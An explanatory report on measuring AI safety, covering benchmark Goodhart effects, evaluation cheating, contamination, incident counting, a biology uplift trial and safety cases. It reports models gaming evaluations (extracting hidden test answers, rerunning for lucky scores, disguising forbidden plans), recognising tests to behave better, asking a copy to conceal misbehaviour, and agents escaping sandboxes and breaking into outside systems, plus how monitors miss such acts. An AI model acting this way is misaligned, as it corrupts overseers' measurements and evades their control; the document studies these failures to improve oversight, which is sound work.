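For some harms, money provides a common unit. The reviewers estimated how much a small chatbot service might pay each year because its model reproduced copyrighted work:

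expected cost = queries × share that are attacks × share of attacks that succeed × share of infringements that lead to payment × cost of each payment

They assumed 1,000 users a day with ten queries each, or 3.65 million queries a year. They estimated that about one query in 100 is an attack, one attack in 100 succeeds, and one successful attack in 1,000 leads to a payment. That gives about 0.4 payments a year. At roughly $31,600 per payment, a typical award by an American court, the cost is around $10,000 a year.

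Some of these numbers are weak. The reviewers had no figure for how many attacks concern copyright, so they used the frequency of well-known jailbreaks of every kind. They estimated the share of infringements that lead to payment by dividing the number of copyright lawsuits by the number of takedown notices, although many lawsuits end without an award.

The largest problem is the figure of $31,600 for the cost of each payment. It is the middle of the awards on a logarithmic scale, but an expected cost requires the ordinary average, which a few very large awards raise. The reviewers place the upper end of the normal range at about $2.9 million. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, their average is about $400,000, and the expected cost rises almost thirteenfold, to well over $100,000 a year.

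The reviewers deliberately chose a typical award to avoid a worst-case estimate. But the same choice would be a serious mistake for a harm such as an epidemic, where the worst cases may account for most of the expected damage. A developer would have to cut its model's failure rate by more than 90 per cent to offset an error of this size in the severity estimate.

### Two models with the same failure rate

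The same review includes an example about teenagers who ask chatbots for help with their mental health. The reviewers tested three models in conversations that were direct, indirect, fictional or spread over several messages. They scored the answers on G-COMP, a scale that psychologists use to rate how competently therapists treat young people. These are the results for conversations about suicide attempts that led to injury:

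| Model | Share of teenagers reached | Answers below the "Good" standard | Monthly interactions | Estimated burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 12.5% | 46,200 | 15,900 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 10% | 9.7% | 14,000 | 7,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 12.5% | 2,300 | 1,200 |

The burden is the number of interactions multiplied by an average of severity times shortfall. Severity runs from 0 to 1, and shortfall is how far an answer fell below full competence. The burden therefore has no natural unit and is not a count of injured teenagers.

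GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 fell below the standard equally often, but the estimated burden from GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times as high, mainly because it has about 20 times as many interactions. The ratio is 14 rather than 20 because the burden per interaction is roughly 40 per cent higher for Claude Sonnet 5. Models with equal failure rates can differ in burden per interaction because a failure rate measures only how often answers fell below the standard, not how far below or in which scenarios.

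GPT-5.6 Sol does better on burden per interaction, which would matter to a parent choosing a chatbot, but it has the highest total burden, which would matter to a regulator deciding where an improvement would help the most teenagers. Ranking the companies by total burden would mostly penalize them for having more users.

Gemini's row doesn't fit the reviewers' formula. If 59 per cent corresponds to 46,200 interactions, 10 per cent should correspond to about 7,800, not 14,000. The numbers would fit if the column counted only below-standard conversations and Gemini's share were 23 per cent. That reading doesn't change the comparison between the other two models, because their failure rates are equal.

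The estimates rest on several assumptions:

- 5.4 million American teenagers have asked generative AI for mental-health advice, and they do so with a frequency that the reviewers assumed;
- each model's share of these conversations follows from how many teenagers use its platform for any purpose;
- teenagers discuss a problem with chatbots in proportion to how common it is in school surveys;
- the severity weights, which came from expert judgement, are about right;
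- the test conversations resemble real ones;
- the language model that scored the answers was accurate.

The evidence for the last assumption comes from only 30 answers. The automated scorer agreed exactly with an expert on 77 per cent of them, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 90 per cent. The assumption about platforms is also doubtful, because teenagers might use one chatbot for homework and another for private problems.

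The reviewers state that the burden doesn't estimate the probability of harm, the number of people harmed or any clinical outcome. It also doesn't account for what the teenagers would have done without a chatbot. Some might have called a helpline, and others might have told nobody.

However, the comparison between models is more reliable than the totals. The number of teenagers, the frequency of their conversations and the prevalence of suicide attempts are the same for every model, so they cancel out when one burden is divided by another. If the reviewers had overestimated the frequency fivefold, every burden would be five times too high, but GPT-5.6 Sol's would still be 14 times Claude's.

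### The objection of false precision

Multiplying several rough guesses can produce a number that looks much more precise than it is. Suppose an estimate has five factors, each of which could plausibly be three times too high or too low. The product could easily be wrong by a factor of nearly 12 if the errors are independent, and by a factor of 243 if they are all in the same direction.

The reviewers discuss a deeper objection from Roel Dobbe, who studies system safety. He argues that AI failures often come from the way people, institutions and software interact, rather than from a component that fails at a steady rate. If so, the factors in a risk estimate are not fixed. For example, once a new jailbreak spreads online, attacks may become more common and more successful, which would make last year's estimate far too low.

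The reviewers reply that nuclear power and aviation are complex in this way too. Engineers in those fields treat such estimates as approximate, use them to compare orders of magnitude and find the main sources of risk, and then add safety margins.

A stronger reply is that an unweighted score depends on the same kind of assumptions, but they are unstated. If a benchmark has 100 prompts about self-harm and 10 about weapons, a plain average gives self-harm ten times the weight of weapons, regardless of how often each harm occurs or how severe it is. The designers may have written more prompts about self-harm only because those were easier to write.

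Every way of combining results requires a choice about how much each category counts. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes an industry and academic consortium's benchmark, which grades a system by its worst category. This prevents good results on hate speech from offsetting bad ones on weapons, but improvement in any other category doesn't change the grade. The benchmark also includes prompts written as if by typical, malicious and vulnerable users. Many systems answered unsafely more often when the user was malicious or vulnerable, so their overall failure rates depended partly on the mix of users the designers chose.

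This reply is persuasive about comparisons, because a critic can replace a stated assumption and see whether the conclusion changes. Both sets of conversations support the claim that Haiku exposes people to more sexual than violent content, but they don't both support the claim that the difference is tenfold. The reply doesn't justify the absolute figures, which a developer could improve by using its own logs instead of WildChat and by publishing a range along with the inputs that affect it most.

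Better logs would help much less with the rarest harms. Even if a million turns contained no request for help with a biological weapon, the true rate could be as high as three in a million, by the rule of three. The few people who ask may also disguise their requests so that a classifier misses them. The damage from one success could range from nothing to thousands of deaths. The prevalence and severity terms are therefore close to guesses, and a change in the refusal rate is very weak evidence of how much the risk has changed.

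## What happens when a safety measure becomes a target

Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Developers put similar pressure on a safety benchmark when they choose or train models by their scores. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a measure can diverge from its goal under such pressure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The distinction matters because a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

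### Regressional: picking a lucky score

Every test score contains some luck, so a developer who picks the system with the highest score is partly picking the luckiest one. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the score M is the goal G plus noise:

M = G + noise

Let G be a system's true safety, and let safety and noise be independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The expected safety of a system that scores m is then m multiplied by safety's share of the total variance:

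E[G | M = m] = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise))

A system chosen for scoring 4 has an expected true safety of 4 × 1/2 = 2. If the noise variance is 3, the expected true safety is 4 × 1/4 = 1.

The choice still helped, because the average system has a safety of 0. With normal noise, a higher score always means a safer system on average, so the developer overstates its progress but still makes some. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since anyone who knows the size of the noise can discount the score. Discounting can also change which system the developer should choose. A system that scores 3 on the better test has an expected safety of 1.5, so it is a better choice than one that scores 4 on the noisier test.

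The same thing can happen with a refusal rate. Suppose a developer trains 150 versions of a model, each of which would refuse 96 per cent of harmful requests in the long run. If their mistakes are independent, the best of the 150 will probably score about 98 per cent on a benchmark of 500 requests. The developer could then announce that it had halved the failure rate, even though no version was safer than the others. Readers could allow for this if developers published the number of versions they had tried, which would take almost no effort.

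Luck matters more when errors are occasionally enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same model and finds only a very weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. But if extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, a higher score among the top scorers can correspond to a lower value of the goal. Selecting more strictly for high scores is then useless or even harmful.

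As a simplified example, suppose the systems above have a noise variance of 1, and a bug in the grading software adds a random bonus of up to 1,000 points to one system in 10,000. If a developer picks the best of 10 systems, almost certainly none of them will have the bonus, and the chosen system's expected safety is about 1.1. A developer who picks the best of 100,000 will almost certainly choose a system with a huge bonus, and its expected safety is about 0, the same as that of a system picked at random.

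Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that nobody can locate such a breaking point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on how far they optimise. Their premise fits this example, since someone who tested 100 systems would have only a 1 per cent chance of seeing the bug. Their conclusion is more debatable, because a developer can track a second, separate measure while optimising and stop when the two diverge. That works if the damage is reversible and the second measure doesn't share the bug, but it would be little help if the first sign of trouble were a system nobody could control.

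### Extremal, causal and adversarial

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a measure beyond the range in which it was a good guide. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. A model that refuses 95 per cent of dangerous requests is probably safer than one that refuses 60 per cent. But to get from 99 to 100 per cent, a developer might have to train its model to refuse every question about poison, including one from a parent whose child has just swallowed bleach. The refusal rate would rise, but the model would become more dangerous to that family.

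In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. Careful medical answers often contain a warning to see a doctor, so a developer might count warnings as a measure of safety. If the developer then trains the model to add a warning to every answer, the count rises but the quality of the advice doesn't change. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example about length. If informative answers tend to be longer, training for length produces longer answers that aren't any better.

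The adversarial form involves another party with its own aims. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In AI safety, the other party may be the model. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will score high on a test of honesty, however it behaves elsewhere. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this mechanism out of its results because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a measure. Current models are capable of it, as the cheating described below shows.

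Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) caution in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that these four categories are "candidate analogues, not diagnoses" for the failures of language models. Several mechanisms could make a model sensitive to the wording of a prompt, for example. To establish a cause, researchers would have to change the pressure on a measure, hold everything else as constant as possible, and check the effect on a separate measure of the goal. Most of the evidence from 2026 does not meet this standard.

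### Cheating on a capability test

METR (2026) tried in June to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same type of software setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others it packed code into its trial submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained. METR had to decide what to do with such attempts, and the result depended almost entirely on that decision:

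| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

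The same uncertainty could affect a safety test, with worse consequences, because a model that fools the grader looks safer than it is. Stealing the answers to a capability test makes a model look more capable than it is, which should at least make its developer more cautious. Evaluators should therefore publish the result under each way of counting cheating, as METR did, along with the rate of cheating, which is itself evidence about the model's conduct.

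METR found it reassuring that the misconduct was so visible. OpenAI had detected incidents during internal use, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and reported them to METR. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer such incidents, because they might have learned to evade detection. A falling count would then be hard to interpret, since training could have made the model honest or taught it to hide its misconduct.

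### Faulty and leaked questions

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model must repair code based on a description of a bug, and hidden tests check the repair. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a February audit of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently. At least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems, had serious faults, which is about 16 per cent of the benchmark. Some tests, for instance, required a function with a particular name that was not in the description.

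OpenAI also looked for contamination, meaning that a model has seen test questions or answers during training. It used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. OpenAI found evidence that models did better on problems they had seen, and concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark.

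OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had also moved its public dashboard to that test, partly to "ground AI safety discussions", according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline with a final human check flagged 200 tasks as broken, while a panel of engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

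The top score, 80.3 per cent, means passing about 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound ones. The best model must therefore have passed at least 105 tasks that they considered broken, or at least 56 by the pipeline's count. Some of these passes may be harmless, since a task can also count as broken if its tests check too little and accept an incomplete repair. Others may be the result of copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

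Neither audit shows that a developer deliberately trained on the answers. The problems came from public code that many companies use for training, and most of the faulty tests were faulty from the start. But OpenAI uses coding results in safety decisions under its Preparedness Framework, so these errors can affect those decisions. Overly strict tests make a model look less capable than it is, while leaked tests make it look more capable, and the two errors may not cancel out.

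Published safety prompts can leak into training data in the same way, and a model that has learned to refuse 500 familiar requests may still answer a new one. Faults are probably also harder to find in safety tests than in coding tests, because an engineer can run a program to see whether a repair works, but experts may disagree about whether an answer would help a poisoner.

### Models that recognise tests

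Even if a developer keeps its test questions secret, the results can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it treats as real and 1 per cent of those it treats as tests. If it recognises 30 per cent of tests, it will misbehave in 7.3 per cent of them. If a later version recognises 80 per cent, the figure falls to 2.8 per cent. The developer would report that misbehaviour had dropped by more than half, although the rate in real use was still 10 per cent.

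In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that after training against covert misbehaviour, models misbehaved less in tests but more often recognised that they were being tested. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

Anthropic's recent system cards contain similar combinations. Claude Sonnet 5 scored better than its predecessor on most measures of alignment, but Anthropic found that it said it suspected it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 also reports better alignment scores alongside what Anthropic called "concerning hints" about evaluation awareness. The two trends could be unrelated, since more capable models should be better at spotting tests whether or not this affects how they behave.

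An experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 gives more direct evidence. Anthropic identified patterns of activity inside the model that represent being tested, and inhibited them during tests. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects otherwise. Anthropic inferred that the model might take part in harmful misuse somewhat more often in real use than its tests suggested.

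This is an intervention, so it is better evidence than a correlation, but Anthropic pointed out another explanation. Asking "is this a test?" may help the model notice suspicious requests. If it does, the model would also ask this in real use, and the inhibition would have removed a working safeguard. thezvi objected that this should not be hard to test. He also noted that the inhibition reduced what the model said about being tested more than its unspoken awareness. If so, the modest increase could understate the full effect. Anthropic still judged the model well aligned, with about as little misaligned behaviour as its predecessor.

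Evaluators can also measure directly whether a model recognises a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute placed four models in simulated work at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It also examined whether the models could distinguish tests from real use and whether they tended to do so. Measuring both is useful because a model that can recognise a test but rarely considers whether it is in one may start considering it after further training.

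Developers can also check how models behave in real work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the company's best results so far on an automated audit of behaviour. Anthropic also monitored internal use and caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. However, the monitor may miss some attempts, and Anthropic's staff are not typical users.

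### Automated researchers that train for the test

One way to test whether pressure on safety scores always ruins them is to build a system that raises those scores as fast as possible and see whether it does badly on anything else. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe such a system in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Their automated researchers, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks, in small open models. For each fault, five of these agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes per attempt and saw the resulting scores on three to five benchmarks.

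By this measure, the methods worked on all ten faults. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. But the agents were trying to raise these scores, and the winning score for each fault was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the winning scores upwards.

The better question is how the methods did on tests the agents had not tuned them on. There were two:

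- Each fault had a hidden benchmark that the agents never saw. The method with the best score on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one for all ten faults. If the methods had made no real difference, the chance of ten improvements out of ten would be about 1 in 1,000.
- Petri, an automated tool that acts out adversarial conversations with a model, provided a further test. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every combination of fault and conversation length.

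The Petri result is the cleaner test of the methods the study finally recommends, because Chen and colleagues didn't use Petri to select anything in this part of the study. They used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so its scores for the chosen ones are also slightly inflated.

This is good evidence that a target can remain useful under considerable pressure. Petri results also tended to improve as the benchmark scores rose, the opposite of what we would expect from a Goodhart effect. But two details show that the outcome could easily have been different. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. And when Chen and colleagues required unusually novel methods, these matched or beat the ordinary ones on the visible benchmarks, but did much better on Petri for power seeking and worse for sycophancy. Methods with similar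 scores can therefore have very different effects on a model.

Some of the agents also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". This is a deliberate form of regressional Goodhart. In other cases, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one flagged attempt, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its fault. However, the monitor was the same model as the research agents, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

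A final trial came closer to real production but provides weaker evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Its best solution closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This time Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score itself, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent check. Anthropic calculated that the method was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production training, although the production training had many aims besides a good Petri score.

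Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 claims that its alignment assessment faces "little significant contamination or Goodhart’s Law risk". A developer that trained its released models on audit scores would find that claim much harder to defend, unless it had another audit that it hadn't used in training.

The study covers known faults that already have benchmarks, and it didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The evidence supports the paper's title, which limits the claim to "well-characterized" faults, but not the broader title of the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner).

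### What test designers can do

Held-out tests, which developers keep away from anyone trying to raise the score, are the most direct remedy for leaked questions. They also help show when a high score was partly luck. In the example at the start of this section, a system that scored 4 on the first test would be expected to score only 2 on a second test with fresh noise. This protection weakens with use, because each time a developer chooses a model by its hidden score, the hidden test becomes a little more of a target. Developers can replace the questions regularly, but then they can't be sure whether a lower score next year means a worse model or harder questions. Private questions are also expensive to write, and outsiders can't check them for faults. Held-out tests do nothing about adversarial Goodhart if the model recognises a new test as easily as an old one.

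Using several measures makes it harder to improve the score by exploiting the quirks of one. Chen and colleagues combined their benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the three results and takes the cube root. If a method closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third, the ordinary average is 60 per cent but the geometric mean is zero. Averaging several measures also reduces noise. With a noise variance of 3, a system that scored 4 had an expected safety of 1. If it averages 4 over three such tests with independent errors, its expected safety is 2.

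Using several measures takes more computing and makes the search harder, since a method that fixes one fault may worsen another. A developer with 20 measures can also advertise only the five with the best results. The calculation fails if the tests share errors. For example, if the same automated judge marks all three tests and misses the same faults each time, the expected safety is still 1. More tests also don't help if the model recognises all of them.

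A third approach is to keep test signals out of training. METR praised OpenAI for not training its models against their chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. If OpenAI penalised bad intentions in that reasoning, the model might learn to leave them out without changing its behaviour. Developers can also filter benchmark questions out of their training data. Developers who keep test signals out give up an easy way to correct a fault they have just found. This approach also does not prevent regressional Goodhart, because a developer that trains 50 versions without any test data and releases the one with the best score has still selected for luck. Staff can also unintentionally let the signal back in by adjusting the training recipe until the test results improve.

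Independent graders help most when the developer has a reason to prefer a certain result, which may happen when a model is near a capability threshold. Their reviews take a lot of work. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems in OpenAI's first audit, for a total of more than 800 reviews of one part of one benchmark. In the second audit, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspect tasks, or 1,430 reviews in all, and they still disagreed with the automated pipeline about dozens of the tasks. Graders may also not be fully independent. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

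Extremal Goodhart can still occur with a fully independent grader, since an honest outsider can keep applying a refusal rate after it has stopped being a good guide to safety. The model can also fool an outsider. METR wrote that ordinary testing before release cannot establish whether a model has learned to evade its developer's monitoring. Establishing this would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

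## Incidents, trials, safety cases and audits as evidence of lower risk

Test scores matter for safety only if they predict what a model does in real work or how much it helps a real attacker. Researchers can study both more directly by counting incidents and running controlled trials with people. Safety cases and audits produce less new data, but they can show whether the available evidence supports a claim of low risk.

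### Counting incidents

In 2026 developers disclosed several cases of their AI agents acting without authorisation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* also lists reports that Claude had hacked three companies and that the UK's AI Security Institute had found 19 instances of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempting attacks.

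Incident counts are based on what models actually did, so they avoid some of the problems with artificial test questions. Adding these figures together would be a mistake, because the 19 are attempts, the three are victims, and the Hugging Face breach was one incident involving several agents. Two counts are comparable only if they use the same definition and the same rule for blocked attempts.

Even with a fixed definition, the count depends on how many incidents the company detects. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after the July breach, OpenAI extended its monitoring beyond high-risk internal uses and frontier training to more model activity involving tools. The company could therefore find more incidents after the change even if its models behaved no worse.

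If a company's agents take 20 unauthorised actions in one year and its monitoring catches a quarter of them, it reports five. If they take 10 the next year but better monitoring catches 80 per cent, it reports eight. The reported count has risen by 60 per cent although the number of unauthorised actions has halved.

The company could separate the two effects by running its old monitoring alongside the new. The old system would catch two or three of the second year's actions, down from five. The company could also run the new system on the first year's records, where it would find about 16 actions. This second check requires complete, unaltered records, which OpenAI has recommended keeping, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

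OpenAI similarly tested its newer safeguards on a single incident by replaying the records of the Hugging Face breach (BusinessToday, *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after the breach, so its engineers knew what they had missed. A better test came in September, when the system flagged a new escape within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

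Evaluators can also compare two monitoring systems to estimate how many incidents both have missed. If system A finds 12 incidents, system B finds 10, and six appear on both lists, then B caught half of A's incidents. If the systems work independently, B probably catches about half of all incidents, so the total is around 20. Together they found 16, leaving about four that neither caught. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations in a similar way. The estimate is too low if both systems overlook the same subtle incidents, which is quite likely if they rely on similar models.

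#### Disclosure and exposure

Outsiders see only the incidents that somebody discloses. If journalists and regulators treat the company with the most reported incidents as the most dangerous, companies have a reason to look less carefully or disclose less. Aviation reduces this problem by keeping blame out of investigations. International rules direct investigators to find out what happened and prevent a recurrence, not to assign liability, as Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation explains in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*. A similar rule for AI would probably make incident counts more complete, though victims would still need another way to hold a company responsible.

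The number of incidents also depends on how much the agents do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that models that work for a long time have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had not captured, and it paused access to the model.

An incident rate therefore needs a denominator, and the choice can reverse the result:

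| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Length of each run | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Incidents | 2 | 6 |
| Incidents per 1,000 runs | 2 | 6 |
| Incidents per 1,000 agent-hours | 2 | 0.6 |

The rate per run has tripled, while the rate per hour has fallen by 70 per cent. The hourly rate is a better measure of how the agents behave, but the people who could be harmed face three times as many incidents. A company should publish the number of incidents and the number of hours, counting only the hours it monitored. It should also state what access the agents had, since an hour in a sealed sandbox puts outsiders in less danger than an hour on the open internet.

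A rate can look reassuring because it is measured over very small units. Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 5, fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses, is useful, but it is counted per response. If an agent gave 1,000 responses in one long task, and each had an independent 0.01 per cent chance of containing an attempt to get around a safeguard, about one such task in ten would contain at least one such attempt.

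Chance also matters when incidents are few. Suppose a company has three incidents one year and six the next, with the same exposure and detection. Even if the underlying rate hadn't changed, six or more of the nine incidents would fall in the second year about 25 per cent of the time.

A company that wanted a lower incident rate could classify serious incidents as "near misses", close alerts as false alarms, or add thousands of hours of trivial agent work to the denominator. An outside reviewer could catch much of this by checking a random sample of alerts and publishing separate rates for risky kinds of work. Neither step would help much with a harm that has never happened, such as an epidemic started with a model's help.

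### A controlled trial in a biology laboratory

For such harms, researchers can instead measure whether a model helps people with the work an attacker would have to do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind so far. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the models.

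The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants had a real laboratory but no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using language models. They attempted five tasks that stood in for the work of building a virus, using a type of virus that isn't known to cause disease. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

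| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The two groups differed by only one person on the main outcome, which is no evidence that models made novices worse. It is also only weak evidence that models made no difference, because the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times.

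The trial was too small because the work proved harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rate they observed in the internet group, they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 320 people per group, about four times as many in total as this one, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent with a standard two-sided test.

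After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that models help at least a little at 85.5 per cent. Participants with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. This analysis deserves less weight than the registered outcome because the researchers chose it afterwards, but it uses much more of the data.

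The trial suggests that mid-2025 models probably gave novices only a modest advantage. This matters for capability thresholds because the same generation of models outperformed experts on written biology tests. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching somebody handle cells teaches things that text can't. The models also often gave wrong answers on the DNA task, which a novice may not recognise.

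#### Why it doesn't settle the question for later models

Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 came out partway through the trial. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes in planning DNA assembly could remove one of the main obstacles. Users may also get better at prompting the models, and companies may connect models to tools that automate laboratory work. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate of the risk from frontier models. No comparable trial of models from 2026 seems to have been published.

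Such trials are slow and expensive, so researchers also test novices at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which 10 people without a scientific background took written tests over two months, and 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer computing tasks. Researchers could repeat this kind of study for each major model, but it leaves out the manual work that most participants in the laboratory trial failed to finish. A sensible compromise would be to run computer studies often and a large laboratory trial whenever they show a big jump.

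Even a perfect trial would measure only part of the risk. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and they studied novices rather than trained biologists. They also switched off the safety classifiers, which was the right choice for measuring what the models could do, but the result therefore doesn't show how well safeguards work. A trial of volunteers also can't show how many people want to carry out an attack.

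A developer that wanted a reassuring result could recruit too few people, set tasks that almost nobody can finish, and announce "no significant difference". There is no sign that Hong and colleagues did this, since they expected much higher completion rates and reported the problem. The Frontier Model Forum was one of their funders and had a representative on the advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design. A trial is evidence of a small effect only if the interval around its estimate excludes a large one.

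### Building a safety case

A safety case brings such results together. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note their history in safety-critical industries. Here is a small, invented one for a chatbot:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Offering this model on our website for the next six months will not make it significantly more likely that a novice produces a dangerous pathogen |
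| Argument A | Even without safeguards, the model gives novices little practical help |
| Evidence for A | A laboratory trial with this model, and scores on virology benchmarks |
| Argument B | Our safeguards would stop novices from getting any help the model could give |
| Evidence for B | A refusal rate of 96 per cent on 500 harmful requests, red-teaming results, and logs showing that the classifier was running |
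| Assumptions | The test requests resemble real ones; attackers are no better at prompting than our testers; nobody steals the model |

The refusal rate is one piece of evidence for one of the two arguments. It can support the claim only if the test requests resemble real ones, an assumption that somebody has to defend separately. Without this structure, a reader might take "96 per cent" as a summary of the whole case.

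The two arguments follow a pattern in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which suggests that developers of current systems could argue that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Developers of much more dangerous models could argue that safeguards are effective or that the model won't use its abilities to cause harm.

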